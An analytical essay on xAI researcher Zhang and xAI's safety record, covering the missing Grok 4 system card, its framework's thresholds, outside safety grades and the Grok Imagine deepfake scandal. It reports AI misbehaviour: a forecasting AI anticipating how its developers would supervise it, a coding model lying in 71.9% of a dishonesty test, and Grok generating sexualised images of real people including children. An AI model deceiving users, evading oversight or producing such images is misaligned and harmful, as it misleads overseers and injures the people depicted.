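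Alexander's first open question is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. This matters a great deal for Epochal's claim that every decision is a prediction. Someone choosing between two policies needs to know what would happen under each, but only the chosen policy produces a result to check forecasts against. A model could become excellent at market questions without learning to compare the two policies.

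Neither Zhang nor Epochal discusses the dangers of superhuman forecasting in the launch coverage by Constantin, 东方财富网, Leiphone or 量子位. One fairly obvious danger is that whoever had such a system first could use it to take money from everyone else in financial markets, or to plan a military or political campaign. An AI that predicted people well enough could also anticipate how its own developers would try to supervise it. Leiphone presented Epochal as an alternative to arguing about how to restrict AI, but that was the journalist's framing, not necessarily Zhang's opinion.

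Forecasting could also make AI safer if it trained models to estimate their uncertainty accurately. Leiphone noted that Zhang had worked on that problem as a doctoral student. A model with accurate uncertainty estimates is less likely to mislead the people who rely on it, although people could still use accurate forecasts to do harm.

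## How does Zhang's record bear on the debate about safety practices at AI companies?

Zhang worked at xAI for more than two and a half years, while AI researchers argued about how much a company like it should have to disclose. The debate includes whether a company racing to scale should have to publish a safety framework, test its models for severe risks and issue a system card before each release, and what its senior researchers owe the public if it doesn't.

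Supporters of these duties argue that without them, outsiders have to take the company's word that it tested a model properly. A deadline before release also means somebody runs the tests while there is still time to act on the results. Critics usually reply that the tests are crude, that a company can publish a fine document and ignore it, and that any delay helps less careful rivals.

xAI had already accepted much of the case for disclosure. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that it did not publicly join the promises that several companies made at the White House in July 2023. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included being open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. So the complaint against xAI was partly that it had not done what it said it would do.

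### xAI's safety documents while Zhang was there

xAI's first safety framework was a draft from February 2025. xAI (2025) wrote that it expected to apply the rules to "future models not currently in development", and that it planned to update them within three months. The final version came out on 20 August, about three months late.

Grok 4 came out in between, in July 2025, without a system card. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quoted a similar complaint from Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, who pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even China's DeepSeek customarily published such cards. Both critics worked for competitors, and Nolan noted that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards were ready. But the absence of a card was not in dispute, and Willison (2025), a software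 developer who writes about AI, also remarked that Grok 4 had no model card.

Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 on "dangerous capability evals". This addressed the charge that xAI had done no testing, but he gave no results, so it did not address the charge of secrecy. Nobody outside the company could answer Marks's questions about which tests xAI ran and "whether they were done properly".

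Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. When asked for its surname, it found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to fix both problems. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help somebody do, such as make a weapon, so they would probably have missed these faults. A system card can also cover how a model behaves in ordinary use, and preparing one might have revealed the faults earlier.

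The August framework set two numerical limits (xAI, 2025). A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of an internal set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. On MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure to lie, its dishonesty rate had to be below 50%.

Neither limit is very strict. If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted questions, and each attempt were independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 attempts. One answer is far from enough to make a weapon, and xAI also promised to filter conversations about the critical steps in making one. The limit for dishonesty is harder to defend. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have passed, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic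 kind of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers never intended.

xAI exceeded even that limit within about a week. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to a later addition to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. In the model card, xAI argued that the model was less capable of dangerous work than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The critic was unconvinced that a coding agent posed little risk of loss of control. That seems right, since an agent that writes and runs programs can do more damage by deceiving its user than a chatbot can.

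This episode is closer to Zhang's work than the dispute over Grok 4's missing card. 凤凰网's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026) named him and Zihang Dai among the early core figures in charge of Grok Code and Grok Imagine. But no source says he approved the release of Grok Code Fast 1, wrote its card or decided the limit could be ignored.

xAI's record did improve after August 2025. It published its first model card, for Grok 4, on the same day as the framework. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, it described training the model to refuse harmful requests, and filters to catch requests about subjects such as biological weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. It reused Grok 4's refusal test, which makes the models easier to compare. Each item in that test is a single message, however, so the test can't show what happens when somebody spreads a harmful request over a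 long conversation.

On 31 December xAI (2025) issued a new version of the framework, which still divided risky behaviour into "abuse potential", "concerning propensities" such as deceiving users, and "dual-use capabilities" such as hacking. By the time Zhang left, xAI had both kinds of document that its critics had demanded, but it was still unclear whether they affected what it released.

### Outside ratings, and where xAI stands in late 2026

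Twice a year, a panel of outside experts grades AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The two most recent rounds of grades cover the end of Zhang's time at xAI and the months after he left.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D− |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
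| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |
| Overall (out of 4.3) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked xAI fourth of eight companies, just ahead of Z.ai and Meta. No company did well. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation.

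xAI had fallen to seventh of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether its models could do AI research. The institute saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Grok Code Fast 1 illustrates the lack of such a procedure.

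Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded the companies on 37 indicators, and each expert could decide how to weight them. xAI's grades probably fell partly because, for the first time since the index began, it didn't return the institute's survey. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, and some of its questions cover matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection. The two indicators added for 2026, on safety incidents and military use, don't explain xAI's lower letter grades, because both belong to "current harms", where it already had an F.

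The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is closer to an opinion than a safety measure. An F therefore shows that xAI gave outsiders little reason for confidence, but it doesn't prove that xAI's internal safety work was equally bad. The evidence also runs to 3 June 2026, almost three months after Zhang left, so the lower grade can't simply be counted against him.

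xAI has published more since then. It now trades as SpaceXAI, and it issued cards for several models during 2026:

- xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, describes training the model to reason about the refusal policy and then using reinforcement learning to improve the line between requests it accepts and requests it refuses.
- SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* announced a staged release, with the consumer apps and X to follow later.
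- In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the company wrote that most of the test results came from the final version it deployed. This matters because a company could otherwise report results from a version that nobody uses.

Grok 4.7 followed in September with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, described as safety upgrades.

xAI has also changed its framework. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) called its evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use" and promised to proceed only if the risks were acceptable. This is much firmer than the August 2025 version, in which xAI reserved the right to decide that a model's benefits outweighed a bad test result. But xAI still judges for itself what is acceptable, and its section on that judgement contains no figure like the earlier 1 in 20, which was a clear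 threshold, though a bad one.

The new framework borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the Future of Life Institute noted that several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Both facts suggest that the law influenced xAI more than its promises in Seoul had. Meanwhile, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies had diluted important voluntary commitments. xAI ranked below the leaders in the index, but even Anthropic, which came first, got only a C+.

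### Grok Imagine

The most serious public failure during Zhang's time at xAI came in late 2025 and early 2026, when people on X could have Grok remove or change the clothes in photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which then spread on X. Many other images showed women who had not consented.

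Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, contacted X in early January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. X then announced technical limits meant to keep Grok from editing photographs to show real people in bikinis or similarly skimpy clothes. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. This implies that X would still allow them where they were legal. The Media Leader understood that the changes applied to Grok's public account on X, so it is unclear what people could do in Grok's separate app.

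Ofcom called the limits a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept investigating, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office began its own inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted explicit images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cited findings reported by Reuters that Grok still produced new sexualised images of people, even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

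Ofcom has not reached a final decision. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. It had also found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X. X fixed this problem, which Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* describes as not directly related to the reports about Grok. The European Commission is also investigating, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only needed to enforce existing law.

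xAI's safety framework would not have prevented any of this, even if the company had followed it perfectly. The August 2025 version concentrated on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and on loss of control. Undressing a stranger in a photograph is neither. The company did know about the danger, since it had listed child sexual abuse material among the subjects that Grok 4.1's filters covered. That card is about a language model, though, and does not show that similar filters protected the image editor. People who want companies to publish safety frameworks therefore can't use this case as proof that a framework would have helped. It is better evidence for testing each product for the ways people are likely to misuse it.

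It is unclear how much of this was Zhang's responsibility. Press accounts describe him as the head of Grok Imagine or one of its leaders. In a June 2026 post, Zhang said a colleague, @imhaotian, drove the product most of the time. This is presumably Haotian Liu, who left xAI on the same day as Zhang.

These accounts are compatible. An executive can be responsible for a product that somebody else runs day to day, and "most of the time" does not mean that Zhang had no part in it. He could simply have been giving a colleague credit in the post. He could also have been distancing himself from a product with a bad reputation, but nothing else he is known to have said supports that interpretation.

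Zhang was still at xAI in January, so it is fair to ask what he knew and did. No source says who decided to let people edit photographs of strangers, who chose the filters or who wrote the January limits. X announced those limits, and Ofcom is investigating X, so people outside the Grok Imagine team may have made some of the decisions. Zhang has not discussed the images in any known public statement. Most of the team has since gone. SpaceX laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

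### What does Zhang's silence show?

Zhang appears to have said almost nothing in public about safety while he worked at xAI, apart from a brief remark at the launch that he hoped AI would turn out well for humanity. This is uncertain because most of his posts are known only through an automatic sorting by topic.

Some people would read this silence as a sign of xAI's priorities. They would argue that founders talk about what their company rewards, so a founder who posts about training and never about safety probably works somewhere that cares mostly about training. xAI's late framework and missing system card fit this reading well.

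But they would fit just as well if Zhang had never posted anything, and his silence adds very little to them. In an invented example, 90% of training specialists at careless companies and 75% of those at careful companies say nothing in public about safety. Someone who first thought xAI was equally likely to be careless or careful, and then learned of Zhang's silence, would raise the chance that it was careless from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%. The silence would be strong evidence only if specialists at careful companies usually spoke up.

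Musk's record is even stronger evidence against this reading. He has warned publicly about AI since 2014, yet his company released Grok 4 without a system card. If his constant warnings don't show that xAI is careful, Zhang's silence is little evidence that it is careless. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about leaders at xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, calling stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

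Alternatively, Zhang may have been a training specialist who talked about training and left policy to others. This fits his career, and xAI had other people for that work. Jimmy Ba reportedly directed its safety efforts, and Hendrycks answered the critics of Grok 4. Zhang's public posts also don't show what he did inside the company. In the August 2025 framework, xAI promised to let employees report breaches anonymously and to protect them from retaliation, but outsiders wouldn't know whether Zhang had used that channel.

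This explanation is better, but safety at xAI was partly a training problem. The company taught Grok to refuse harmful requests through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are parts of post-training. If Leiphone was right that Zhang ran post-training, he could have discussed how well Grok's refusals worked without discussing policy. He had even co-written a paper, on prover-verifier games, about getting answers from an untrusted AI.

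Igor Babuschkin shows that a technical founder of xAI could talk about safety in public. In his farewell post of August 2025, a month after the dispute over Grok 4, he wrote that his new investment firm would support AI safety research and that a dinner with Tegmark had helped inspire it. But he was leaving xAI, and safety was a selling point for the new firm. The post was also full of praise for xAI and did not mention the missing system card. His example makes Zhang's silence look more like a choice, but it is little evidence that Babuschkin had been more careful than Zhang at work.

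Zhang's obligations to the public depend on how much one expects of people in his position. On a demanding view, senior researchers should object publicly when their company breaks a safety promise, because they know things that outsiders can't find out and are hard to replace. On a more modest view, they should do their own work carefully, object internally and refuse to take part in a release they think is dangerous, because if they criticized the company publicly, they could lose the influence they need to change anything.

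The modest view is more realistic, and few of the people discussed here met the demanding one. Marks and Barak criticised xAI, but they worked for its rivals. However, outsiders can't check whether anyone has met the modest standard. Zhang may have argued for more testing at xAI, or he may have thought the testing was adequate, and his public record doesn't show which. This is a good reason to make the company responsible for publishing, rather than rely on the consciences of its staff.
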